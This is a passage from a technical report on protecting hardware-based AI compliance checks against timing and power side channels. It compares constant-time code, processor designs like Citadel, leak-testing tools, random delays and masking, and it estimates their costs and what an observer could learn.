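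Blanco and colleagues define speculative constant-time security, a stricter standard than ordinary constant-time security. It requires a program's branches and memory addresses to be identical for any two secrets, even when the attacker controls every wrong guess the processor makes. A program can meet this standard by keeping a flag that shows whether it is running on a wrong guess, and replacing each risky address with zero while the flag is set. It must protect some writes as well as reads. In their example, an attacker tricks a program that protects only its reads into writing a secret key into a public table.

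This protection typically slows cryptographic code by less than 1%, because most of its branches and addresses are public. A version for arbitrary programs, which treats all data as secret, slows standard benchmarks by about 150%. Blanco and colleagues' method protects only the operations that secrets could influence. A compliance check written in constant-time style from the start should have a slowdown at the low end of this range, but ordinary software moved into an enclave might slow down more.

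Another approach changes the processor instead of the program. In *Citadel*, Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) built an enclave processor for software not written in constant-time style. It stops wrongly speculated instructions from accessing memory that the enclave shares with others, and it ran a private inference program with less than 5% overhead.

Drean and colleagues deliberately leave the program's total running time unprotected. They consider timing attacks a lower risk because they are slow, and cite one that extracts only 15 bits an hour. At that rate, an attacker could still learn the job type, which is a single bit, in four minutes. Citadel can also turn off speculative execution for constant-time programs, but doing so made a cryptographic library take nearly ten times as long. A small core designed without speculative execution would avoid this trade-off but would be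 slower at everything.

### Testing for leaks

Wichelmann calls constant-time code challenging to write and prone to subtle mistakes, so developers use tools to help find those mistakes. Some tools, such as Dudect, measure a running program. Dudect times the program on two groups of inputs, usually one fixed input and many random ones, and uses a statistical test to check whether the timings differ. It works on any machine with a good clock and would catch an effect like Hertzbleed if the test triggered it, but it can miss a leak that appears only for unusual inputs.

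Some tools analyse the code. Ct-verif tries to prove that a program's branches and addresses are the same for any two secrets. ElAtali describes a similar tool that tracks variables the programmer has marked as secret through the program. It can raise false alarms, but any program it passes will run on BliMe without breaking the processor's rules.

Wichelmann's tool, Microwalk, runs a compiled program on random secrets, records which code and memory the program uses, and looks for differences between runs. It estimates how much each difference reveals about the secrets. Because Microwalk doesn't need source code, it was able to find unknown leaks in Microsoft's cryptographic library, and Wichelmann has extended it to RISC-V. Under a treaty, each side could use it to test the machine code that runs on the guarantee processor.

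All of these tools depend on someone specifying what is secret. If a tester gave Microwalk 1,000 random models of the same size, it would find no difference in how the check reads them and would miss the leak through size. The test inputs have to differ in size as well as content.

### Random delays as an alternative

Gu and colleagues suggested constant-time handling and random noise as alternatives for the GSP's memory transfers. Making the transfers a constant size seems to add little overhead, because padding all 4,394 of them to 4,096 bytes, the largest size, would mean moving only 18 megabytes over the life of a virtual machine.

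When a compliance check has a large timing leak, adding random delays works less well than making every check do the same amount of work. By the earlier formula for distinguishing two known averages, an observer needs about n = 10.8 × (σ/δ)² timings to reach a 5% error rate. Check times for the 7- and 15-gigabyte models in Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype differed by 12.6 seconds. Forcing an observer to collect 1,000 timings to tell them apart would require delays with a standard deviation of two minutes. Delays spread evenly between zero and seven minutes would achieve this but add three and a half minutes to the average check. Scanning the full memory at the prototype's speed takes under five minutes and hides the difference completely.

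Evenly spread delays protect even less than the formula suggests. If a check finishes sooner than the larger model could be hashed, it must have involved the smaller one. This would happen in 3% of the smaller model's checks, so 100 timings of that model would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such check. A cluster of 100 chips could produce those timings in a single round.

Noise is more useful against small timing differences that remain after the designer has fixed the amount of work. If a 10-microsecond difference remains and the check adds delays that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, an observer would need almost 11 million timings to detect it. With hourly checks, that would take more than 1,200 years on one chip, but only 45 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips if the observer could time each one. The average delay would be a tiny fraction of a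 second, so it would add almost no overhead to the fixed work.

A power meter would defeat delays of either kind, because it shows when the processor stops working and starts waiting.

### Power and masking

Constant-time rules do nothing about power, which still varies with the data, and ElAtali explicitly leaves attacks through power measurements out of Dolma's scope.

Masking is the main defence. The chip splits each secret into random shares that reveal nothing individually, and calculates with the shares. Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 16. The chip picks a random share, say 12, and sets the other to 9, because 12 + 9 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. To multiply the secret by 3, it multiplies each share by 3, giving 4 and 11, which add up to the right answer, 15. The chip picks new shares each time, so the power it uses on either share has no fixed relationship to the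 secret. An attacker would have to combine measurements of both shares, which takes more recordings, and designers can add more shares to make the attack harder still.

Multiplying two secrets takes more computation. If each is split into two shares, the chip needs four multiplications instead of one, plus fresh random numbers to keep the results independent. A check that recomputes a job's arithmetic would require this extra work, since the operator may want to hide both the weights and the data they multiply.

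Lee and colleagues review masked accelerators and find that many defences at least double the chip area and power. One strong method splits each value into three shares and raised an accelerator's energy use nearly 38-fold. A redesign brought this down to 5.5 times, with 64% more area, by restricting the model's weights to powers of two. A compliance check could not use this restriction, because it has to repeat whatever arithmetic the operator's job did. Most of the designs handle small models and simple number formats, while AI training mainly uses floating-point numbers.

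A 38-fold increase would raise the power of the 6-watt guarantee processor imagined earlier to 228 watts, or 19% of a Blackwell chip's power. This is a rough estimate, because the check would spend much of its time hashing and counting, where masking has a different overhead. But it suggests that masking every calculation would be excessive protection against a leak that takes hundreds of checks to detect on a shared power supply.

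Masking protects only the values a check processes, so it would not hide a model's size unless the designer also fixed the amount of work the check does. The signing key is a better candidate for masking because it is only about 32 bytes long and stays the same for years. Masking the few calculations that use the key would add little time to a check that already spends 14 seconds reading memory.
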